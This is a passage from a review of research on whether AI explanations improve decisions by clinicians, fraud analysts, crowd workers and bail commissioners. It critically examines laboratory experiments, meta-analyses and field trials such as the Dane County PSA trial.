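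Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected them. In Zewe's article, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, while laypeople use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians had little accuracy to lose, since they were right on only 11.5% of cases on their own. The laypeople chose between two answers and started at 70%, so bad advice could lower their accuracy much more.

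A comparison with 320 medical students who did the physicians' task is fairer, but it has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and found more of them among students. Each person saw only two or three wrong predictions, so a physician who ignored the AI completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three in four chance of being called deferential. If students knew less than physicians, they would be called deferential even more often, whether or not they trusted the AI more.

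The order of advice did not affect final accuracy for physicians or laypeople, but seeing the AI's advice first increased the share of deferential participants in most groups. Among physicians, the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 percentage points.

Other experiments are no clearer on whether expertise helps people use explanations. Among the clinicians who read breast images, years of experience had no significant effect on accuracy. Laypeople gained almost as much as factory workers from heat maps of circuit boards. A proper test would give the same task to people at several levels of skill and compare how often they abandon a correct first answer. Most of these experiments either gave professionals unfamiliar tasks or did not record their first answers.

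### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, found more benefit from written reasoning. They gave 101 radiologists 20 published cases (2,020 assessments in total), each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no reasoning, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

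| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no reasoning | 75% | +5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first in list) | +2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant. Radiologists who saw this reasoning were right 7.2 percentage points more often than those who saw little or none, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was correct.

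But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15, and the extra correct diagnosis can raise a radiologist's score by five points. Spitzer and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where all three formats were equally correct or incorrect. On those cases, radiologists were right 94% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 90% with little or no reasoning, but the effect was not significant. This check leaves out the cases where the advice made the most difference, so it may underestimate the benefit. In a statistical model that covered all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning.

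The figures on wrong advice raise more doubt about the proposed mechanism. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often than the group that saw five diagnoses, but about as often as those shown little or no reasoning. When the diagnosis was right, they followed it 94% of the time if the step-by-step explanation contained mistakes and 91% of the time if it did not. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, mistakes should have made them more hesitant.

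The poor result for the list of five is also a reason for caution about aids that show doctors several hypotheses, because naming alternatives did not stop radiologists from accepting a wrong first choice. GPT-4's list put one diagnosis first and argued that it was the best fit, whereas Miller's evaluative AI would let the doctor choose which diagnosis to examine and show evidence for and against it. The step-by-step format did better than the list among both general radiologists and subspecialists working on cases in their own fields.

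Layout alone may matter less for accuracy. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with an AI's reasons shown as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The layout had no significant effect on accuracy, but the doctors were right on 97.5% of cases with a more reliable AI and 95.5% with a less reliable one, which left little room for a better layout to help. The doctors found decision trees the least demanding and trusted highlighted text the most. Asking them which format they trusted would therefore not have shown a hospital which one led to better diagnoses.

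### Explanations of a biased model

Supporters of explanations hope they will help doctors notice when a model relies on the wrong evidence. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this by deliberately biasing some models. The study took place in 13 US states and used nine written cases of hospital patients, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Some clinicians saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw explanations that marked parts of an image.

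The clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher with a standard model and explanations than without AI, a gain that reflects the combined effect of its predictions and explanations. With biased predictions, accuracy fell 11.3 points below the unaided level, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce this drop.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, which gave doctors the clue they needed to spot the bias. But a coloured patch over a bone doesn't show that the model is treating signs of old age as evidence of disease. The doctor has to notice the patch, work out what the model is using that area for, and then decide to distrust the prediction.

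An interpretable model could make the problem easier to see. If a scoring system added two points for being over 80, a doctor could read this in the list of items instead of inferring it from a picture. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a model, and some doctors might still accept the total without reading the items. It would probably be safer for experts to look for misleading terms before anyone uses the model, as physicians did when they removed the asthma term from the pneumonia model. They would then have time to compare many patients, while a doctor on a ward has to make a decision with only one prediction to look at.

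### Fraud analysts

Experts outside medicine also have to decide quickly whether to trust a score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with three professional analysts who check online orders for fraud. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, scored each order. The company automatically approved orders with low scores and declined those with high ones. Analysts reviewed the orders in between, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They could approve an order, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

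The researchers tested seven displays, each on 500 orders. Besides SHAP and LIME, they used TreeInterpreter, a third method that credits each input with part of the score. They also created fake explanations, some from randomly chosen inputs and some from clearly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's time stamp.

Accuracy was not the main measure, because mistakes have different costs. With the values that the researchers chose, wrongly declining a legitimate $100 order loses $80 in present and future sales, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300. They divided the total loss by the revenue that perfect decisions would have produced:

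| Shown with the order | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Time per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79 seconds |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51 seconds |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67 seconds |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 66 seconds |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 58 seconds |
| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56 seconds |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62 seconds |

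The score made analysts faster and more accurate, but did not significantly change lost revenue. Analysts declined fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of fraud, and missing fraud costs more than declining a legitimate order. Adding explanations did not significantly improve decisions over the score alone, and slowed analysts down overall. The real explanations did no better than the fake ones.

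The analysts could tell the difference, however. They were sure of their decision on 24% of orders with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME, and they were less confident with the fake explanations. The more sensible an explanation looked, the more confident they were, but their decisions did not improve.

With three analysts, one person's habits can affect the averages. All three also saw the real explanations before the fake ones, and they may have learned to ignore explanations by the end. That would make the fake explanations look less harmful than they were, but it would not explain why the real ones failed to help.

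An earlier experiment with the same analysts, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had more favourable results. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, analysts became less accurate when they saw the score, and explanations recovered much of the loss. But half of the orders in that test were fraudulent, and every mistake counted equally. Analysts used to much less fraud could easily approve too many orders there. An explanation that made them more suspicious would then raise their accuracy in the test without being useful at work.

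In interviews, the analysts said the explanations drew their attention to parts of an order, but they wanted more context, such as how those details related to past decisions. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes an aid that gives similar context for matching academic papers with reviewers. It highlights similar passages in the submitted paper and the reviewer's profile, without trying to explain the model's score. Compared with seeing the score alone, participants did better with the highlights and worse with standard explanations. The participants were stand-ins for the conference organisers who assign reviewers, and the task was simplified, so the result needs testing with real organisers.

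### Which results apply to interpretable models

| Who | Aid | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 clinical staff reading EEGs | Prototype model | Whole aid against no aid | Accuracy rose from 47% to 71% |
| 10 clinicians estimating fetal age | Prototype model | Explanation against prediction only | Error fell from 15.7 to 14.3 days, not significant |
| 48 factory workers | Heat map | Explanation against score only | Balanced accuracy 96.3% against 88.6% |
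| 113 radiologists reading chest X-rays | Heat map | Explanation against score only | Balanced accuracy 83.8% against 79.1% |
| 35 neurosurgeons | Heat map | Explanation against prediction only | Accuracy 88.5% against 87.7%, not significant |
| 28 clinicians reading breast images | Marked tumour location | Added detail against classification only | Accuracy 7 points lower, in a fixed order |
| 153 primary care physicians | Written explanation | Explanation against prediction only | Gain of 17.7 points against 25.8, not significant |
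| 101 radiologists diagnosing published cases | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning against little or none | Accuracy 7.2 points higher, partly from better advice |
| Hospital clinicians in 13 US states | Image explanations of a biased model | Explanation against prediction only | No significant reduction in harm |
| 3 fraud analysts | SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter | Explanation against score only | No better decisions, and slower |

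Of the ten experiments, only those on EEGs and fetal age tested interpretable models directly, and only the one on fetal age measured the effect of the explanation separately from that of the prediction. The models in both experiments have an opaque feature extractor. None of the ten experiments tested a scoring system or an additive model, whose users can follow the whole calculation.

The other eight results apply to interpretable models by analogy, and the strength of the analogy depends on the display. An additive model would show a fraud analyst much the same thing as SHAP does, a short list of inputs that raised or lowered the score. Its list would be more faithful to the model, but the analysts did about as well with random inputs as with real explanations, so greater faithfulness alone might not have helped them. The analogy is weaker for a checklist like 2HELPS2B, because the specialist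 has to examine the evidence for every item before getting a score.

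## Meta-analyses and the laboratory studies beneath them

Ten sonographers or three fraud analysts are too few to show whether an explanation has a small benefit. Meta-analyses can detect smaller effects because they pool many experiments and give more weight to the precise ones. But they rely heavily on studies of laypeople, who are easier to recruit than specialists.

### Advice with and without explanations

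*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on decisions with a right answer, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It excluded experiments in which the same people tried several kinds of support, since what they learn from one may carry over to the next.

| Comparison | Participants | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
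|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation against no advice | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Prediction and explanation against prediction only | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. That benefit varied widely. In the comparison with no advice, Haag attributes 86% of the variation to real differences between experiments rather than chance, so 0.52 is a poor estimate of how much any particular aid helps. The effect of adding explanations varied less, and most of its variation came from five unusual results. Without those five results, the average effect was 0.10.

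The true effect of explanations may be smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which comes from flaws such as unclear random assignment or selective reporting. The effect was 0.28 in studies at high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.05 in those at low risk, where it was not significant (−0.04 to 0.14). Only four of the 33 studies were at high risk, but without them the overall effect falls to 0.07 and is no longer significant. The estimate also combines 68 comparisons, many of which share a task and a model with others from the same study. They therefore provide less evidence than 68 independent comparisons would, and the estimate's confidence interval may be too narrow. These results don't rule out an effect, since the low-risk studies are compatible with 0.09 as well as with zero.

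Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation. Explanations that show which inputs mattered, such as highlighted words or heat maps, had an effect of 0.11. Similar examples had an effect of 0.07, and counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the prediction, had an effect of −0.02. The estimates for examples and counterfactuals are uncertain by about 0.2 in either direction, so these differences don't justify preferring highlighted words or heat maps.

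### How small 0.09 is

A g of 0.09 means that a typical person who sees explanations scores higher than 54% of the people who see only the prediction, compared with 50% if explanations had no effect. By comparison, a typical person with explained advice scores higher than 70% of people without advice when g is 0.52.

Converting g into correct answers requires knowing how much people's scores vary. In an experiment on beer reviews described below, the standard deviation was 5 to 6 percentage points, so a g of 0.09 would be about half a point, or one more correct answer in 200. Scores vary more in short tests because luck matters more. If people are right 75% of the time, luck alone produces a standard deviation of 12.5 points on a 12-case test, so a g of 0.09 would be at least 1.1 points.

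Even an improvement of half a percentage point could be worthwhile. An expert who decides 2,000 cases a year would get ten more right, which would be a clear gain if reading the explanations took no extra time. But an experiment would need about 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small. None of the experiments with specialists had close to that many, so their non-significant results can't distinguish a small benefit from none.

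### What one of these experiments looks like

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, ran the experiment with reviews and law school questions that Guo and colleagues re-analysed. In earlier experiments, the AI was usually much more accurate than the participants, who would have done best to copy it, so Bansal, Wu and colleagues matched the model's accuracy to an average person's. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and those who passed a screening test either judged 50 beer or book reviews or answered 20 law questions. Participants learned the correct answer after each case. For the reviews, they earned a bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time, so copying the model, which was 84% accurate, would not earn it.

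On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. They were right 89% of the time when they saw the model's prediction and confidence, and 88% when the model also highlighted the words behind its prediction. The team tried several other designs, such as highlighting the evidence for both answers, highlighting both only when the model was unsure, and having a person choose the highlights. None was significantly better than showing the prediction and confidence alone.

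The small overall difference combined two larger ones in opposite directions. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes about books on their own and learned to rely on it less. A pooled average near zero can therefore include both explanations that help people and explanations that mislead them, and the average depends on how often the models in the experiments were right.

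### Showing people the model itself

The highlights for reviews came from LIME, so they may not have matched the model's calculation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem by showing people the model itself. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated New York apartment prices. Haag's analysis does not cover estimates of this kind. The simpler version of the model started from a constant and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw these weights, and others saw only the prediction. Another version used eight inputs. Both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's estimates had to come from the presentation.

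People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Hatherley and colleagues value this kind of understanding, but here it did not improve decisions. Participants followed this model no more closely than the eight-input model with hidden weights. On ordinary apartments, every version helped, but people would have done better by copying the model's predictions. Those who saw all eight weights made the largest errors, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

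Seeing the weights also made people worse at correcting a serious mistake by the model. It greatly overpriced a test apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Participants who saw the weights could have worked out why, but they lowered the price less than participants who did not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. The difference disappeared in one follow-up experiment where participants estimated all the prices before seeing the model, and in another where a message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

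Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this weakness themselves by reading the model's weights, and they designed the apartment to expose it. This is another reason for experts to look for faults before anyone uses a model, as physicians did with the asthma term. However, the study tested laypeople on a single task, and an estate agent might well have noticed the extra bathrooms.

### Better than the person but worse than the AI

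The apartment experiments fit a wider pattern. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07).

The negative result is compatible with Haag's 0.52, which measures the improvement over people alone. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the expert got 70 right alone and 79 with the aid, while the model alone got 80. Haag would count this as a gain of nine correct answers, while Vaccaro and colleagues would count it as a loss of one in their main analysis. Their figure of 0.64, which also measures the improvement over people alone, is fairly close to Haag's. The 0.64 may be somewhat too high, because they found signs that studies showing such an improvement were more likely to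 be published.

The result also depends on who is better at the task:

| More accurate alone | Person with AI against the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| Person | 0.46 |
| AI | −0.54 |

When the AI was better than people, they did much better with its help than alone (g = 0.74), but they would have done better still by following it every time. This matters for interpretable aids because formulas have usually matched or beaten experts at prediction since Meehl's time.

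Neither explanations nor confidence figures made a significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. However, it tests explanations less well than Haag's does, because it compared results across experiments that also differed in their tasks and models. Haag compared people with and without explanations in the same experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis could also have missed explanations that help with some kinds of AI but not others. They suspected such interactions but had too few studies to detect them.

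### Explanations with outcome feedback

One such interaction might involve outcome feedback, which means telling people the correct answer after each case. Someone who gets feedback can learn which explanations tend to accompany the model's mistakes. Berger and colleagues went back to the 74 papers behind the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues and found that only ten gave feedback during the main task. Participants typically completed 30 cases in one session without practice. In the August 2026 version of their reanalysis, Berger and colleagues report these results for experiments with explanations:

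| | Effect sizes | Person with AI against the better of the two (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the analysts' assumptions. The estimate with feedback is positive, but the true value could easily be zero. The estimated difference between the two rows is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, there was no clear sign that feedback helped.

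This is only a correlation, because none of the experiments randomly varied whether people got feedback. The 24 effect sizes also come from just four papers. In one of them, Bansal and colleagues deliberately chose cases on which people and the model were about equally accurate, which makes it easier for the two together to beat either alone and could explain part of the positive result. Berger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other study characteristics included one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. But four papers are too few for such adjustments to separate feedback from everything else the experiments had in common.

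The table also doesn't show what explanations add when people have feedback. That requires comparing people who got feedback and explanations with people who got feedback and the prediction alone. Bansal and colleagues made this comparison and found no significant benefit from explanations. In another of the four papers, Alufaisan and colleagues had people predict new arrests, and according to Haag's summary, explanations did not significantly help there either.

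The idea is still worth testing directly by randomly varying both feedback and explanations. Berger and colleagues looked at three datasets with results for every case and found that people learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had informative signals. Longer experiments might show more. Haag excluded 19 articles because participants did not see explanations during the task. Some of these gave explanations afterwards to help people with later cases, so the 0.09 leaves out much of what people might learn from explanations.

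Feedback is also harder to give at work than in a laboratory. A doctor who stops an EEG recording may never find out whether the patient later had a seizure without outward signs. Berger and colleagues note that people learn less when feedback is late or unreliable.

### Why counts of positive studies can mislead

Explanations seem to fare much better in some reviews of work with clinicians. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers 51 studies, 34 of which explicitly measured the effect on diagnosis or other clinical decisions. Of these 34, 23 reported an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found harm. A reader could easily conclude that explanations help two-thirds of the time.

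The main problem is that the reviewers accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI at all, so a "positive" study may show only that the prediction helped. They cite the experiment with 35 neurosurgeons as an example of improvement, although they note elsewhere in the review that the heat map added no significant benefit over the prediction alone. They also report that 31% of the changes neurosurgeons made after seeing the heat map were wrong.

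A count also ignores the size of each effect and the precision of each study. Suppose explanations have a true effect of 0.09, and many teams test them with 50 people in each group. Because of chance variation, about 67% of the teams would find a higher average score with explanations, but only about 7% would find a significant improvement. The share of studies counted as positive therefore depends heavily on whether an improvement has to be significant to count.

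Many of the imaging studies were even smaller. The median number of clinicians was ten, and the reviewers rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias. Small studies are also more likely to overestimate an effect if researchers mainly publish the encouraging ones. The reviewers did not attempt a meta-analysis because the studies differed too much.

A stricter selection gives a less favourable count. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, reviewed experiments and real-world studies with at least 30 healthcare professionals. Of the 13 that examined how explanations affected performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. In three studies, explanations were more likely to lower performance when the AI was wrong. This count has the same weaknesses, but requiring more participants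 per study probably removed some positive results that were due to chance.

The imaging review favours similar cases and named concepts over heat maps, which is encouraging for prototype and concept models. The reviewers suggest that examples make clinicians compare alternatives actively. But the largest experiment they cite in support, with 118 participants, did not use clinical experts, and they cite it mainly for trust, understanding and satisfaction. Two small studies, with 10 and 16 clinicians, reported better diagnostic accuracy with contrasting explanations or similar cases.

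### What the pooled experiments leave out

All 370 effect sizes in the analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues come from laboratory or online settings, 332 of them from single-session studies. They therefore provide little evidence about a neurologist who uses the same aid every week, learns its weak points and can ask a colleague about a strange result. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between types of participant, but this doesn't show that specialists and laypeople respond to explanations in the same way.

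Neither meta-analysis separates experiments by whether people could check the answer, which Fok and Weld consider the main condition for an explanation to help. The average of 0.09 could therefore combine a few useful explanations with many useless ones. A factory worker who compares the highlighted part of a board with a faultless board may gain much more than 0.09, while someone predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again may gain nothing.

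Most of the explanations in Haag's analysis were post-hoc, and it included too few interpretable models to compare the two types, so the pooled effect can't show whether faithful explanations work better. The apartment experiments suggest that faithfulness isn't enough, but they tested only a linear model on a task in which users, unlike those of 2HELPS2B, did not have to code any evidence.

The experiments also used AI models from before 2025. If a newer model is more accurate than its user, the two together have less room to outperform the model alone. Explanations that persuade the user to accept the model's answers would also look more useful, so future experiments could report larger benefits from explanations simply because the models have improved.

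## Trials and observations in working courts, hospitals and agencies

Field studies are rarer than laboratory experiments, but they can show how judges, doctors and social workers use a decision aid over months, and what happens to the people they decide about. Most compare the whole aid with no aid, so they provide much better evidence on whether an aid helps than on whether its explanation adds anything.

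### A points score for bail hearings

One of the most thorough field tests of an interpretable aid took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a hearing soon after an arrest, a court commissioner decides how the person can leave jail before trial. The options include a signature bond, which requires no upfront payment, and cash bail, for which the person must first deposit a set sum. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner saw a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) score in about half of these hearings.

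The PSA is a scoring system developed with money from Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation. The Practice's *Judging from Empirical Research* (2017) lists its nine factors. Age at arrest is one, and the other eight concern the current charge and criminal history:

- whether the current offence was violent
- whether another charge was pending
- earlier misdemeanour convictions
- earlier felony convictions
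- earlier violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- an earlier sentence to incarceration

The nine factors do not include race or gender. Different combinations of them produce a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court, another from 1 to 6 for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. The published points for missing court can be added by hand. A pending charge and an earlier conviction are worth one point each, and one missed court date in the past two years is worth two. Someone with all three has four points, which corresponds to a 4 on the six-point scale.

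A second step, the Decision Making Framework, turns the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision. Each jurisdiction sets its own framework to fit local law, resources and values, so the recommendation reflects policy as well as prediction. The commissioner's printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the defendant's age and criminal history, on which they were based.

According to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020), each hearing took three to seven minutes, with a prosecutor and usually a public defender, who also received the printout. Court staff produced the printout for even-numbered cases and withheld it for odd-numbered ones. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so this was nearly as good as random assignment. One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the overwhelming majority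 of cases, so the trial mostly measured one person's response to the score.

### The selective-labels problem

It is hard to tell whether a bail decision was right. If a person on a signature bond is arrested again, the commissioner's mistake is visible. If the commissioner sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

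Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how the random assignment gets round it. They count two kinds of error: a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and needless cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Only the number of errors of the first kind is known. But in each group,

share who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond = share given one who did + share given needless cash bail.

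Random assignment makes the left side the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the printout raises the first term on the right by one percentage point, it must lower needless bail by one point. The researchers can calculate this change without knowing the amount of needless bail in either group.

An early analysis of the trial's first year, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, gives the counts for 1,891 people:

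| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

With the PSA, signature bonds followed by a new arrest were 1.1 percentage points less common. Signature bonds with no new arrest were 0.7 points more common, so needless bail must have been 0.7 points less common. Together, these two kinds of error fell by about 1.7 points. The 95% confidence interval for this simple comparison runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of 5 or 6, so it is compatible with either no effect or a fairly useful one.

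Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of these interim data and adjusted for the defendants' characteristics. The commissioner's decisions differed from the PSA's recommendations in just over 30% of cases. Showing him the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change either kind of error. The results were similar whether the PSA recommended cash bail or a signature bond, so there is no evidence that the printout helped him choose which recommendations to overrule.

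The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still estimate a range for how well it would have done alone, because the outcome is known for everyone who got a signature bond, including people for whom the PSA had recommended cash bail. The outcome under a signature bond is unknown only for people who got cash bail when the PSA had recommended a signature bond, so the researchers assumed the best and worst possible outcomes for them.

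On this estimate, the PSA alone would have imposed substantially more needless bail than the commissioner did. Whether it would have done worse overall depends on how much each error costs. If *ℓ* is the cost of one needless cash bail relative to one signature bond followed by a new arrest, the total cost is

share of signature bonds followed by a new arrest + *ℓ* × share of needless cash bail.

When both types of error were weighted equally (*ℓ* = 1), the comparison between the commissioner and the PSA was inconclusive for defendants as a whole. The commissioner clearly did better once *ℓ* reached 1.78. The PSA did not clearly do better at any value of *ℓ* between 0.01 and 100.

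Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the cases in which the commissioner should see the score. The best rule they found was to show it only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on. Under that rule, the estimated error rate was only one percentage point lower than if he never saw the score.

The method assumes that the printout can affect a defendant's behaviour only through the bail decision. That assumption is doubtful in Dane County. Greiner and colleagues report that the commissioner usually mentioned the PSA aloud when announcing his decision. When he ordered supervision without naming a level, the county's pretrial office used the PSA's recommended level if there was a printout and its own judgement if there was not. The printout could therefore have changed how closely staff supervised defendants even when it did not change their bail.

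### The final results

Comparing the two groups' outcomes directly doesn't require that assumption. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results, with all 30 months of cases and two years of follow-up. The PSA moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new arrests, for example, 45% received signature bonds when the commissioner saw the PSA and 58% when he did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

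These changes in bail did not lead to better outcomes. New arrests occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it, a difference well within chance. Violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either. The interim analysis by Imai and colleagues had suggested that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for high-risk men. But the final report found no evidence that the PSA improved or worsened racial or gender disparities, according to Currin's (2026) report for the county, *Failure to Appear in Court*.

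Danser and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the lack of effect. The PSA did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly from the lowest scores to the highest. Bail also seems to have had little effect. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, for example, low cash bail. If so, even a commissioner with perfect predictions could have prevented few crimes or missed court dates through bail decisions.

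The commissioner may also have learned little from the PSA. Hanson told the researchers that it mostly used factors he already considered important, although he sometimes learned from the printout of pending cases that the prosecutor did not know about. He also said that, with experience, he could partly guess the scores he was not shown, which could have made the two groups more alike and hidden some of the PSA's effect.

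Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have" and believed it improved his decisions. He told a researcher he would be "astonished" if it turned out to have no effect. As in the laboratory studies, an expert's satisfaction with an aid was a poor indicator of its effect.

The trial can't show whether the visible inputs mattered, because nobody saw the recommendation without them. Testing this would have required only a second version of the printout that left the inputs out.

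The county expanded its use of the PSA without waiting for the results. According to *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), staff would print the PSA for all eligible defendants from January 2020. Currin reports that the county still uses the PSA.

### The same score in other courts

A second randomised trial, in four Utah counties, shows that the PSA's effect on bail depends on the local judges and framework. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases. The Utah judges were usually harsher than the PSA, whereas in Dane County the PSA was usually harsher than the commissioner when the two disagreed. The Utah judges imposed cash bail against the PSA's recommendation for release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the PSA, and in 46.1% when they did. The PSA recommended release in about two-thirds of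 cases, so judges imposed cash bail in about 72% of those cases when they saw the recommendation, compared with about 80% when they did not.

Utah judges made these decisions from files, without a hearing, so defendants couldn't know whether the judge had seen the PSA. The researchers also obtained the files, including the police officer's account of the arrest, and used this information to compare decisions made with and without the PSA under many different values. The more harm they attributed to cash bail itself, the more often decisions made with the PSA rated better. Under other values, the result was ambiguous or decisions made without the PSA rated better.

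*Triage Score* also argues that a risk score gives judges the wrong information. It predicts what a person will do if released, but the judge needs to know how bail would change that. Two defendants who each have a 40% risk of a new arrest would get the same score. If cash bail would lower the first defendant's risk to 10% and leave the second's at 40%, the judge has a safety reason to impose it only on the first.

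The proposed "triage score" would estimate what happens under each possible decision and weigh the harm of needless bail as well as the harm of crime. It would be harder to build than a risk score, because each defendant's outcome is known only under the decision that was made. Imai, Shin and colleagues describe the method but have not built a score for use in court.

Evidence on the PSA from elsewhere is more favorable but harder to interpret. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* reports that Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the PSA, without an increase in missed court dates or new charges. But the county changed other policies at the same time and had already been using a different risk assessment. Dane County also made other reforms around the start of its trial, such as text-message reminders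 of court dates, but these affected both randomly assigned groups, so the researchers could separate their effects from those of the PSA.

### A seizure score on hospital wards

The evidence on 2HELPS2B in everyday use is weaker than the evidence on the PSA, because the hospitals that reported their results had no randomised control group. At the three campuses in Texas, Valaparla and colleagues compared recording times in the two months before the score appeared in EEG reports with the four months after. The average for patients with low scores fell at every level but stayed above the recommended time:

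| Score | Recommended | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours |
| 1 | 12 hours | 27.6 hours | 22 hours |
| 2 | 24 hours | 30.8 hours | 26 hours |

The reported 22.5% reduction matches only the drop from 28 hours in December to 21.7 hours in February. The average fell by about 16%, from about 27 hours across both months before to 22.6 hours across all four months after. The number of patients with recordings longer than a day fell from 12 in January to none in April, so doctors may have adjusted gradually.

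Valaparla and colleagues conclude that the shorter recordings were safe because no low-scoring patient had a seizure. They excluded patients who had seizures from the comparison, but all 18 excluded for this reason in the later period had scores above 2, so the exclusion did not hide any low-scoring patient with a known seizure. A bigger problem is that an EEG can't detect a seizure after the recording stops. A chart review found no later seizures, but many seizures have no outward sign, which is why the hospitals use EEG. This is another case of selective labels, since shorter recordings leave fewer opportunities to discover a mistake.

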